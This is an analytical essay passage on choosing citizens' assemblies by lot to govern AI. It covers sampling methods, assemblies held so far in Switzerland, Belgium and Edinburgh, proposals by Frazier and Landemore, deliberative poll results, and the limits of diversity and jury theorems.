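Lever also objects that minorities remain outnumbered under both a plain lottery and proportional quotas, since quotas only reproduce the population's majority. She is right about the numbers, as the earlier example of a permanent minority showed. She adds that elected legislatures can give minority representatives guaranteed committee seats or vetoes, but that these are hard to justify in a random body because no member has a better claim than another to speak for anyone. But a random body could require a two-thirds majority for some decisions, which would protect large minorities without giving any member special powers.

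None of these datasets includes an election, so they cannot show whether lotteries are more equal than elections. Jakobi's figures on the German parliament suggest that the gap between graduates and other people can be very large in elections. An education quota would close that gap. Abizadeh's case for lotteries is therefore stronger if it rests on spreading office more widely rather than on giving everyone the same chance.

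### A list of everyone

The first lottery is equal only if organisers can reach everyone. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) explains that reaching everyone is simple in the Nordic countries, which have central population registers. In Britain and the United States, organisers use postal lists to invite random households, and these lists underrepresent rural areas and Hispanic and non-English-speaking households, among others. If only one person per household can volunteer, someone who lives alone also has a better chance of being picked than someone who shares a home with four other adults.

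In Germany, each municipality keeps its own register, and organisers have to ask each one for access. The organisers of an assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident of the country the same chance of an invitation, about 1 in 4,200. At that rate, a village of 1,000 people would be due about a quarter of a letter. One solution is to give the village a 1 in 420 chance of receiving 100 letters. Many municipalities refuse to let organisers contact more than about 10 per cent of their residents, which limits how many letters a small place can receive.

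Earlier German organisers had to relax their conditions on the number of letters or municipalities. Gölz and colleagues provide methods that meet all the conditions. One of these is a simple procedure that, under mild assumptions, needs at most two more municipalities than the minimum.

No register lists all of humanity, so a worldwide lottery could work in a similar way. Suppose organisers want a panel of 1,000 and ten volunteers for each seat. If 4 per cent of people respond, they would need to invite 250,000. They could draw 100 districts, with each district's chance proportional to its population, and invite 2,500 people at random in each. A district of p people would have a 100p/N chance of being drawn, where N is the world's population, and each resident would then have a 2,500/p chance of being invited. Each person's overall chance of an invitation is the product, 250,000/N, or about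 1 in 32,000, whatever the size of their district.

This calculation needs an accurate population count for every district and a complete list of residents for the 100 districts drawn. If a census counts only half of a district's people but the local list includes them all, each person has half the proper chance. Anyone left off the list has no chance, and refugees, people without papers and people in informal settlements are especially likely to be missing. French organisers have recruited members by dialling random telephone numbers, which requires no register but excludes people without a phone and favours those with more than one number.

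Organisers would also have to decide whether to set quotas for countries. If every country were guaranteed a seat on the panel of 1,000, a person in a country of 10,000 people, roughly the population of Tuvalu, would have about 800 times the average person's chance of 1 in 8 million. Without that guarantee, most draws would include nobody from a country that small.

Governments would also have to allow the draw. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's population, so if either refused, more than a billion people would have no chance of being picked.

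## Assemblies on AI so far, and proposals to give them power

Assemblies on AI met in Belgium in 2024 and in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025, with members drawn by lot. A later event at the University of Edinburgh produced a recommendation for a citizens' assembly on AI, but was not one itself. Its 99 participants came mostly from particular sectors, and there is no mention of a lottery in the university's account.

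The table compares the three events, using EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, and Wetherall-Grujić's *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (2024).

| | French-speaking Switzerland | Edinburgh | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, with the University of Geneva | University of Edinburgh | Belgian presidency of the Council of the EU |
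| Members | 40 | 99 | 60 |
| Selection | Weighted random draw from volunteers | People from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic society and the wider public | Random draw from volunteers, with quotas |
| Time | Four days in November 2025 | One day | Three weekends, February to April 2024 |
| Question | What society and politicians should do about AI | How Scotland and the UK should build, fund and govern AI | What Europe's vision for AI should be |
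| Formal power | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

### What the assemblies did

For the Swiss assembly, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. The organisers sent each person a survey on AI. Of the 734 people who completed it, 177 said they were interested and free on all four days. The organisers then set each volunteer's probability of selection so that the group would come close to the targets for age, sex, education and political outlook, and drew replacements for people who declined. On average, each person who was sent the survey had a 1 in 175 chance of a seat.

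Graduates made up 44 per cent of the people who completed the survey, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the 40 members. The weighting did less to correct the under-representation of the political right. People who placed themselves at 8 or above on a left-right scale from 0 to 10 made up 11 per cent of the survey sample, 7 per cent of the volunteers and 8 per cent of the members.

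The members spent the first day and a half mainly on presentations by experts and a discussion with two national politicians. They then listed the issues that mattered most to them, cut the list to five, drafted proposals in small groups, and debated the proposals as a whole group. The organisers count 20 proposals, although the final list has 19. The proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow good practice. Authors could refuse to let AI use their work. The members also wanted more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together in person.

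The assembly's proposals differed in some ways from the concerns people reported in the survey. Ninety per cent of respondents thought AI systems should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine, but the assembly designed a label for work made by humans. Sixty-three per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their opening statement, the members asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves, but none of their proposals would restrict which systems companies may build or release. This may be because a Swiss assembly has little influence over the American and Chinese companies that build the most capable systems. The survey is a rough guide to opinion in the region, since only about 10 per cent of the people invited completed it.

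In a questionnaire at the end, 39 members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average and said they now had a more favourable view of AI. One of their proposals was lasting funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL, which had convened them and supplied one of the main speakers.

The EPFL AI Center describes the results as a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political debate. Its February 2026 report names no public authority that had promised to act on the proposals or reply to them.

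The Belgian panel had a more powerful convener, because in the first half of 2024 Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet. The organisers invited 16,200 people, and more than 1,000 registered interest. A third of the 60 members were aged 16 to 24, partly because the organisers expected AI to affect young people most. At their first weekend, the members chose to discuss the environment, defence and security, health, the EU's place in the world, work and education, and democracy and the media.

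However, the panel came too late to affect the EU's main law on AI. The European Parliament held its final debate on the AI Act between the panel's first and last weekends. The members were due to present their conclusions to policymakers, journalists and companies on 25 May 2024. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, described a standard for success that didn't require any rules to change. He told Wetherall-Grujić that it would be "an amazing success" if officials took the findings into account when they drew up the strategic agenda on AI, or if a later presidency held its own assembly.

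The Edinburgh participants made recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments. They wanted private companies to show a public benefit before getting access to data from Scotland's National Health Service, and they wanted clearer rules on who is legally responsible when decisions informed by AI harm patients. They also asked the Scottish government for sustained investment in AI skills.

Their main request to the UK government was for a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with its own resources and a continuing role in decisions. Unlike a four-day assembly, whose members then go home, a permanent body could follow up on its earlier advice. The Edinburgh Futures Institute describes this as a recommendation, and the announcement does not report that any government had agreed to it.

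### Whether any assembly has had binding power

No assembly chosen by lot appears to have had binding power over AI. The Swiss and Belgian panels could only advise, and AI companies that ran consultations have kept the final decision for themselves. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reviews several of these in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

Her best example of an effect on a model is from 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. But Anthropic was free to ignore the exercise afterwards. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, which a small internal team had written with input from the model and a few outside experts.

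An authority can promise to read a panel's report, answer it publicly, or carry out its decisions. The 2024 paper *Democratic AI is Possible* proposes a framework of "democracy levels" for evaluating efforts to make decisions about AI more democratic. It treats the question of who should steer AI as partly about existing institutions and power structures, which can ignore a panel no matter how fairly its members are drawn.

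The earlier arithmetic applies to a panel that holds one full unit of control. If a government gives way to a panel of 40 in one of every ten disagreements, the panel has about a tenth of the control over those decisions, and each member has 1/400 instead of 1/40. If the government never gives way, the members have no control, although they may still have influence in Dworkin's sense if they persuade the public or the minister.

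Wetherall-Grujić reports a small but growing backlash from critics who think assemblies take power away from elected representatives, and replies that assemblies usually only make recommendations. That is a fair defense of the Belgian panel, but anyone who wants to give an assembly real power over AI can't use it and has to explain why a few people drawn by lot should be able to overrule elected politicians.

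### How far global plans have got

Landemore (2023), writing with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, called early on for the global public to help govern AI. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a Global Citizens' Assembly in March 2025. Its first subject would be climate change, in time for the COP30 climate conference, but Patel and Wilson saw AI as another subject it could take on.

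The Global Citizens' Assembly also supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give community assemblies and global citizen deliberation a place in international AI governance. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026. By September, it was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Connected by Data, one of the supporting organisations, was the campaign's interim secretariat.

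Campaigners hope to connect this work to the United Nations. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes two new UN institutions, neither of which is a citizens' assembly. All 193 member states established the first by resolution, a Scientific Panel of 40 researchers that published its first assessment of AI on 1 July 2026. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI, was due to meet for the first time a week later in Geneva to turn such evidence into direction for policymakers. On 31 July, the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations on how the next Dialogue could support a citizens' track.

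The UN has a body of experts and a forum for policymakers, but the public's part in them is still mostly a proposal. A toolkit could help many towns hold their own assemblies, but it would not by itself give anyone a say over a company on another continent.

### A council that chooses AI constitutions

AI companies increasingly write constitutions, which set out the values and rules their models should follow. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026), who writes about AI and law, objects that a few private companies currently write these constitutions without any formal democratic oversight. In response, he proposes using the US government's buying power.

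He would create a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected citizens who together represent the country. They would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. The council would choose three constitutions, and the federal government would require the models it buys to follow one of them.

AI companies, universities and non-profit research organisations could submit constitutions, as could members of the public who collected at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would check the submissions for missing parts and serious risks, and evaluate how models trained on each constitution behave. The council would make the final choice. CAISI could reconvene the council if new capabilities made one of the chosen constitutions inadequate, and the next council could keep, amend or replace all three.

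No company would be legally required to take part. Frazier expects few to give up federal contracts, and he thinks large firms and other buyers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. Both predictions are plausible, but the council's strength depends on them. A company that earned most of its money from consumers or foreign customers could decide the contracts weren't worth the trouble. It could also sell the government one model and everyone else another, since Frazier explicitly allows models trained to different standards.

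The council would also choose from documents that other people had written. If its three favourites were constitutions that leading companies already used, it would be approving their current practice. That could still be useful, because a company that weakened its constitution would then risk its federal business, at least until a new council met.

Having three constitutions instead of one could help minorities, depending on how the members vote. If they fill each place by a separate majority vote, the same 51 members could choose all three. But if each member votes for one constitution and the top three win, any 26 members who vote together are sure to get their choice. Three other constitutions would need at least 26 votes each to keep it out, or 78 in total, and the remaining members have only 74. A view held by 40 per cent of the population would have at least 26 supporters on more than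 99 per cent of purely random councils.

Even then, the companies would choose which of the three constitutions to adopt. If no company chose the minority's constitution, the minority would have gained only a place on the list.

Unlike the release of self-designing AI, this decision would usually be reversible. A bad choice would last two years, or less if CAISI called the council back. The proposal's main weakness as a way of sharing control over AI is that only Americans could get a seat, although people all over the world use American models.

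### Landemore's consultation in three tiers

Landemore's plan covers the whole world. Given a few years, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She doubts there is enough time, so her August essay proposes starting with something faster and adding the assemblies later.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. The models would then summarise the answers in an interim global constitution that keeps regional differences visible. Landemore thinks this could take only months because the companies already have the users. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, and more than 900 million people were using Google's Gemini each month.

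In the second tier, people would deliberate online, with AI systems facilitating, and revise the draft. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore sees the UN as the natural body to convene that assembly.

Only the last of these would use sortition on a large scale. The first would be more like a very large survey of people who use certain products. If a billion people answered and their answers counted equally, each person would have a billionth of the influence. A company's model would determine how the answers were combined.

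Landemore accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models often had more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. To address this, she proposes that several models debate the draft, leaving a record of the positions considered, and that people then check it.

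She defends a flawed start by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the constitutions away. The comparison is less reassuring than she suggests, because those corrections often took more than a century, while the argument for starting with chatbots is that there may be very little time. If time ran out after the first tier, people without access to the chatbots would have had no say in the text that remained.

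The constitution would be binding only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could appeal to it, and violators would damage their reputations. Landemore adds that countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips and computing power. That would be a much stronger incentive than reputation, but an assembly couldn't withhold chips itself, so the governments and companies that control them would have to agree to do so.

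### An assembly as witness to a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of the most capable AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that companies and governments still can't simply agree to slow down, because each fears that a rival will race ahead. It proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

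Their argument uses the stag hunt, a model from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Each hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to an AI company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth 0. The company should slow down if it believes there is more than a 60 per cent chance that all its rivals will too. If there are five rivals and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent (0.9⁵), so the company races. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the figure rises to 77 per cent and the company slows down, so a fairly small increase in trust can change the outcome.

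Landemore and Tang say that this trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators inspect their internal work. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, and this arrangement may not satisfy a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly drawn from many countries would have no commercial reason to favour one company.

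The proposal depends on the situation being a stag hunt. If a government thinks that winning the race alone would be worth 12, more than the 10 from a shared slowdown, it should race even if it is sure that everyone else will keep their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about rivals does not solve it. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That may be right, but a government that thinks disaster is unlikely will see the situation differently.

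An assembly would also have to rely on the evaluators for the facts, since 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen people could not detect a secret training run themselves. They could judge whether the evaluators were being open and whether a slowdown's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It is much less clear whether officials in Washington and Beijing would trust such a group more than their own intelligence services.

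Tang does not want everything to slow down. In a Japanese television interview on 21 September, summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang called the growth of AI capabilities good in itself. But Tang worries that society's ability to check for damage may not keep up, and so thinks all such checks should be open and what AI systems do should be verifiable.

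Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets, and argues that known and safe uses, such as translation, should keep accelerating. Tang would also redirect computing power to areas known to be safe from systems even less well understood than rockets. An assembly that took this view would have to decide which systems belong in which category, which is harder than voting yes or no on a general slowdown.

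By October, Tang and Frazier were discussing the subject together. Frazier writes in the introduction to their conversation, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), that polls can only broadly indicate how the public might judge different proposals for regulation. This is a reason to ask people for more than a quick answer, whether or not their conclusions are binding.

### The chance of getting a seat

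If each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States had the same chance of a place on Frazier's 100-seat council, that chance would be 1 in 2.7 million per term. Over 60 years of adult life, a person would see 30 councils with a total of 3,000 seats, so their chance of ever serving would be about 1 in 90,000.

This assumes that everyone would accept. In Switzerland, 177 of the 7,000 people invited, or about 2.5 per cent, were interested and free for four days. Frazier would ask people to serve for more than two years. If 2.5 per cent of American adults were willing to serve, each of them would have a chance of about 1 in 68,000 per term, and all other adults would have no chance.

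With a council of the same size for the world's roughly 6 billion adults, the lifetime chance of serving would fall to 1 in 2 million. To give each adult a 1 per cent chance, 60 million people would have to serve over 60 years, or about a million a year. With two-year terms, there would be 2 million members at a time, enough for 20,000 councils of 100.

People in smaller populations have much better odds of serving. French-speaking Switzerland has roughly 1.8 million residents aged 16 or over. If it held an assembly of 40 every year, each resident would have about a 1 in 750 chance of serving over 60 years. But a regional assembly can decide how local schools use AI far more easily than what an American company builds.

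Shorter terms would also improve the odds. If Frazier's council changed every month instead of every two years, the lifetime chance of serving would be 24 times as high, or about 1 in 3,750. But members would then train for three months to serve for one, and each council would have little time to see the effects of its decisions.

### More seats, less power in each

Adding seats to an assembly divides the same control among more people, so each seat has less power. Seats with different terms and different numbers of colleagues can be compared by converting each share of control into the equivalent time spent deciding alone. For example, a person who holds 1 per cent of the control for two years has the equivalent of about 7.3 days of sole control.

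If S people serve during a period of T years and divide control equally, each gets the equivalent of T/S years of sole control. Each adult's expected share does not depend on the number of seats. For 6 billion adults over 60 years, it is about a third of a second.

The table assumes that a binding world authority makes all decisions about AI, and that nobody serves twice.

| Arrangement for 6 billion adults | Seats in 60 years | Lifetime chance | Equivalent time in sole control |
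|---|---|---|---|
| One council of 100, two-year terms | 3,000 | 1 in 2 million | 7.3 days |
| One panel of 1,000, replaced yearly | 60,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 9 hours |
| 10,000 panels of 100, replaced yearly | 60 million | 1 in 100 | about 32 seconds |
| 100,000 panels of 100, replaced yearly | 600 million | 1 in 10 | about 3 seconds |
| Everyone votes on everything | everyone takes part | certain | about a third of a second |

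If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being selected, those selected therefore have only about 100 times the influence they would have had if everyone voted. Each member of the single council would have 2 million times as much influence as in a worldwide vote, but almost nobody would ever be a member.

Splitting the work among many panels is less bad for their members than it seems from the 32 seconds, because each member would still have a hundredth of the control over their own panel's question, such as how hospitals in one region use AI to set priorities for treatment. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries to oversee artificial general intelligence. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests tasks that could go to separate groups, such as setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and reviewing afterwards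 whether institutions acted legitimately.

But the extra panels don't improve anyone's chance of deciding a particular question. If one of the 10,000 panels decides whether companies may release AI systems that design their own successors, each adult has a 1 in 60 million chance of being on that panel.

An authority also cannot put a single irreversible decision to many panels and let any one of them approve it. With 40 per cent support for release and no deliberation, more than 150 of the 10,000 panels would probably vote in favour, and one vote in favour would be enough to allow the release. A world authority could use thousands of panels for local and reversible questions, but it would need a single body for rules that apply to every company, and hardly anyone would ever get a seat on that body.

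## Studies of what randomly chosen people can judge about AI

To use power over AI well, panel members would have to learn facts, weigh values and predict consequences. For example, to decide whether companies may release AI systems that design their own successors, they would have to learn what such systems can already do, weigh how much danger people should accept for faster medical research, and predict how likely a release is to end in disaster. Someone who has learned the facts and thought hard about the values may still get the prediction badly wrong.

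### Learning the facts

The best evidence comes from deliberative polls, a method Fishkin developed. Participants fill in a survey, read a briefing with arguments for and against a list of proposals, discuss them in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then fill in the survey again. Unlike members of most assemblies, they don't have to agree on recommendations. Many of these polls have a control group, which fills in both surveys but doesn't deliberate.

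*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a Norwegian poll on AI in public services. Meta, which owns Facebook, has since run several polls with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one about chatbots, and *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* (Stanford CDDRL) covers its successor in five other countries. Another report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) covers glasses with a built-in AI assistant. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab) describes a poll the lab held without Meta, on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, housing and healthcare.

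| Poll | Subject | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, June and September 2022 | AI in public services | 118 | 89 |
| Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, October 2023 | Chatbots | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, 2024 | AI agents | about 900 | about 1,000 |
| United States, October 2025 | Colorado's AI law | 202, plus 52 from Colorado | 273, plus 67 from Colorado |
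| United States, November 2025 | AI glasses | 319 | size not given |

Only some of these people were chosen by lot from the whole population. The Norwegian researchers drew names at random, but for the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov invited people from its panels, which anyone can join, and weighted the answers to match each country's population.

In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, participants answered five multiple-choice questions before and after the event.

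| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What it means for a language model to hallucinate | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants learned the meanings of terms much better than how the technology works. The 2023 forum had a similar quiz, and scores rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of country and question. The largest gain was in Germany, where the share who knew what a hallucination is rose from 39.5 to 60 per cent. Chang and colleagues found that the gains coincided with fewer "don't know" answers, so people seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge more than corrected mistakes.

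These results are modest, since the 2023 briefing contained every answer. The quiz figures also cover only participants, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice. The Norwegian poll did have a control group. Participants' rating of their own knowledge of AI rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.01 in the control group, though self-ratings may not reflect what people actually learned.

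Even a large gain on a good quiz would not show that people make better decisions, because someone can define a hallucination correctly and still misjudge whether a hospital should rely on a chatbot.

### Weighing values

The Norwegian participants considered whether the state should use AI to decide where to settle refugees, whom to release from prison on parole, and which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. They rated their support from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The averages come from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024).

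| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |

On the parole question, the average participant went from slightly against to slightly in favour. The control group's views barely changed, so news events are unlikely to explain the shift. But participants read a briefing, talked to each other and heard experts, and the results don't show how much each of these contributed. A third group that only read the briefing would have shown whether the discussion added anything.

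The researchers drew 24,001 names to recruit 207 people across the two groups. Of these, 61 per cent had higher education, compared with 37 per cent of everyone drawn. Weighting the answers by age, sex and county barely changed the results, but the weights did not correct for education.

Most opinions in the 2023 forum did not change measurably. Chang and colleagues compared participants' changes with those of the control groups on 36 proposals and found statistically significant differences on 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. That is 30 of 144 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about seven. The largest shift was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points more than in the control group, on a ten-point scale. In Spain, support for using past conversations if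 users knew about it and could delete their history rose by almost a point more than in the control group. Participants seem to have considered the conditions of use as well as whether they liked chatbots.

In Germany, participants became about 0.7 points less favourable to chatbots that seem human and don't tell users they are AI. People in the control group, who did not attend the deliberation, became 0.5 points less favourable, and the difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance. Without a control group, the participants' change would have looked like an effect of deliberation.

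The control groups are also imperfect, because people who spend a weekend discussing AI may differ from those who fill in a form. Only 39 per cent of the people invited to the 2023 forum took part, while 74 per cent of the control group finished the second survey. In Germany, the two groups already disagreed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Dropout was also high in an Indian poll that Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* analyses, where 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups completed the final survey.

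In the forum on AI glasses, opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Support fell only from 18 to 16 per cent, so most of the net change came from people who had been undecided. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63 to 80 per cent. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports how the control group compared with participants before the event but not how the control group's opinions changed, so these shifts are harder to interpret than the Norwegian ones.

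In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, more people saw AI as good for their own lives after deliberating than before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. Meta sells AI products and has an interest in that result, but support also rose in the Norwegian poll, which the country's research council funded, so company sponsorship cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants had also tried the technology in the meantime. In the United States, the share who had used a chatbot rose from 60 to 71 per cent around the 2023 forum.

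A forum in November 2025 brought together 503 people from India and the United States to discuss AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them in medicine and finance, but were open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Weighing convenience against control in this way is sensible and requires little technical knowledge.

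### Predicting consequences

The surveys contain some predictions, but nobody has scored them, so we can't tell whether participants' predictions became more or less accurate when they changed. In 2023, participants in all four countries became less likely to agree that chatbots would make students lose the ability to think critically. Agreement fell by 7 percentage points in Brazil and by less than 1 in the United States. In 2025, participants became more likely to think that AI glasses would help them do what they need to in daily life, but less likely to think the glasses would help them do what they need to at work.

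In a better and fairly cheap test, organisers could ask participants, the control group and a group of specialists for the probability of events with a deadline, such as a government ordering a company to withdraw an AI model within a year. After the deadline, they could score the answers by squared error, where lower is better. Someone who gave 70 per cent to an event that happened would score 0.09, and someone who gave 20 per cent would score 0.64.

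Citizens' knowledge of AI should be compared with that of the people who would otherwise decide. The Norwegian research project behind the 2022 poll also surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, the programme of fAIrgov's closing conference, says that citizens reported knowing the least about AI and administrators the most. A briefing might close much of that gap for a panel. But the survey measured how much people thought they knew, so it does not show that politicians would predict the effects of AI any better than citizens.

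### Can a diverse group beat the experts?

Some theorists argue that a randomly chosen group can solve problems better than a group of the most able people. The best-known support for this is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Landemore relied on it in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason* to argue that large, inclusive groups make good decisions.

The theorem is about people searching for the best solution to a problem. Each solution has a fixed value, and everyone agrees on the values. Each person starts from some solution, improves it in their own way, and stops when they can't find anything better. In a group, another member then carries on from there. The theorem has three main conditions:

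- No single person can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the group has not reached the best solution, at least one type of person can improve on the current one.
- One type of person does better on average than every other type.

Suppose there are four emergency plans for an AI accident, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Engineers can turn plans 1 and 2 into plan 4 but see nothing wrong with plan 3. Nurses can turn plan 3 into plan 4 but cannot improve plans 1 and 2. If every starting plan is equally likely, an engineer working alone reaches an average value of 3.75 and a nurse 2.75. A group with at least one of each always reaches 4. A group of 100 engineers still averages 3.75, because none of them sees anything wrong with plan 3.

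Hong and Page's proof works in much the same way. A large enough random group will almost certainly include every type of person. If the population is also large enough, its best individuals will all be of the same type, like the 100 engineers, so the random group does better.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out that this theorem is trivial because it compares a group containing every necessary skill with a group of clones. It also has little to do with random selection, since one engineer and one nurse picked by hand would do just as well as the random group. The clones don't represent real experts, because a sensible government would seek advice from people with different skills, such as a security engineer, a doctor and a lawyer.

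Thompson's criticism of the theorem seems right. But Landemore also argues, without relying on the theorem, that nobody knows in advance which perspectives future problems will require. That is a reasonable case for choosing a legislature at random, because a legislature has to deal with almost everything. The case is weaker for a panel on a single technical question, where organisers have a good idea of which skills they need.

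Random panels may also lack rare skills. If 1 per cent of people have a useful kind of experience, such as running a small hospital's computer system, a panel of 40 has a 33 per cent chance of including someone with it, and a panel of 100 has a 63 per cent chance. If only one person in 10,000 can tell from technical records whether a company trained its model safely, even a panel of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Assemblies make up for this by calling experts, but the members then have to recognise good advice.

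The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better. People who disagree about how much risk is worth taking do not meet that assumption, so the theorem does not support the idea that diverse groups are better at settling questions of value.

### When everyone reads the same briefing

Condorcet's jury theorem offers a simpler reason to trust a panel, but only if its members judge independently. In that case, the majority of a large panel is almost certain to be right even if each member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Members who all read the same briefing may not judge independently, because an error in it can push them all the same way.

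Suppose a briefing on whether a safety test works has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. Each panel member has a 65 per cent chance of reaching the right answer if the briefing is sound, and a 35 per cent chance if it is misleading. On average, a member is right 59 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35). The table compares this panel with one whose members are also right 59 per cent of the time but make independent errors.

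| Panel size | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 11 | 73% | 71% |
| 101 | 97% | 80% |
| 1,001 | more than 99.9% | 80% |

When all members of a panel get the same briefing, the panel is right almost exactly as often as the briefing is sound. Enlarging the panel from 101 to 1,001 members barely improves its accuracy. A large majority is also less reassuring than it looks, because a bad briefing would produce one just as easily as a good one.

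Organisers could split the members into five panels of 101 and have a different team write each briefing. If each briefing independently has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, there is about a 94 per cent chance that a majority of the panels would be right. But if all five teams rely on the same company's test results, their mistakes are not independent. Letting members call their own witnesses could also help by making the panels' mistakes more independent.

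Discussion also makes members' errors less independent, because members persuade each other. But if one member notices that a safety test left out the most dangerous cases and tells the others, their answers become both more alike and more accurate. Condorcet's theorem doesn't account for discussion, so it cannot show whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

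The August 2026 essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* considers four tasks and argues for giving assemblies some but not others. The tasks are setting out what society values and how much risk it will accept, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing how to respond to an emergency, and reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately.

The essay argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to questions of value. Its example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while debating who should bear the burden. The polls offer some support for this view, since participants could weigh privacy against convenience without understanding how a language model works.

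Values alone often don't settle a decision, though. Suppose an assembly would allow the release of self-designing AI only if the chance of mass deaths were below 1 in 10,000. If one team of specialists puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 50, the rule doesn't determine whether to allow the release. The assembly could add that regulators must use the highest estimate from any qualified team, or that companies must convince most of the teams. An assembly could reasonably decide this too, because how cautious to be when experts disagree is largely a question of values.

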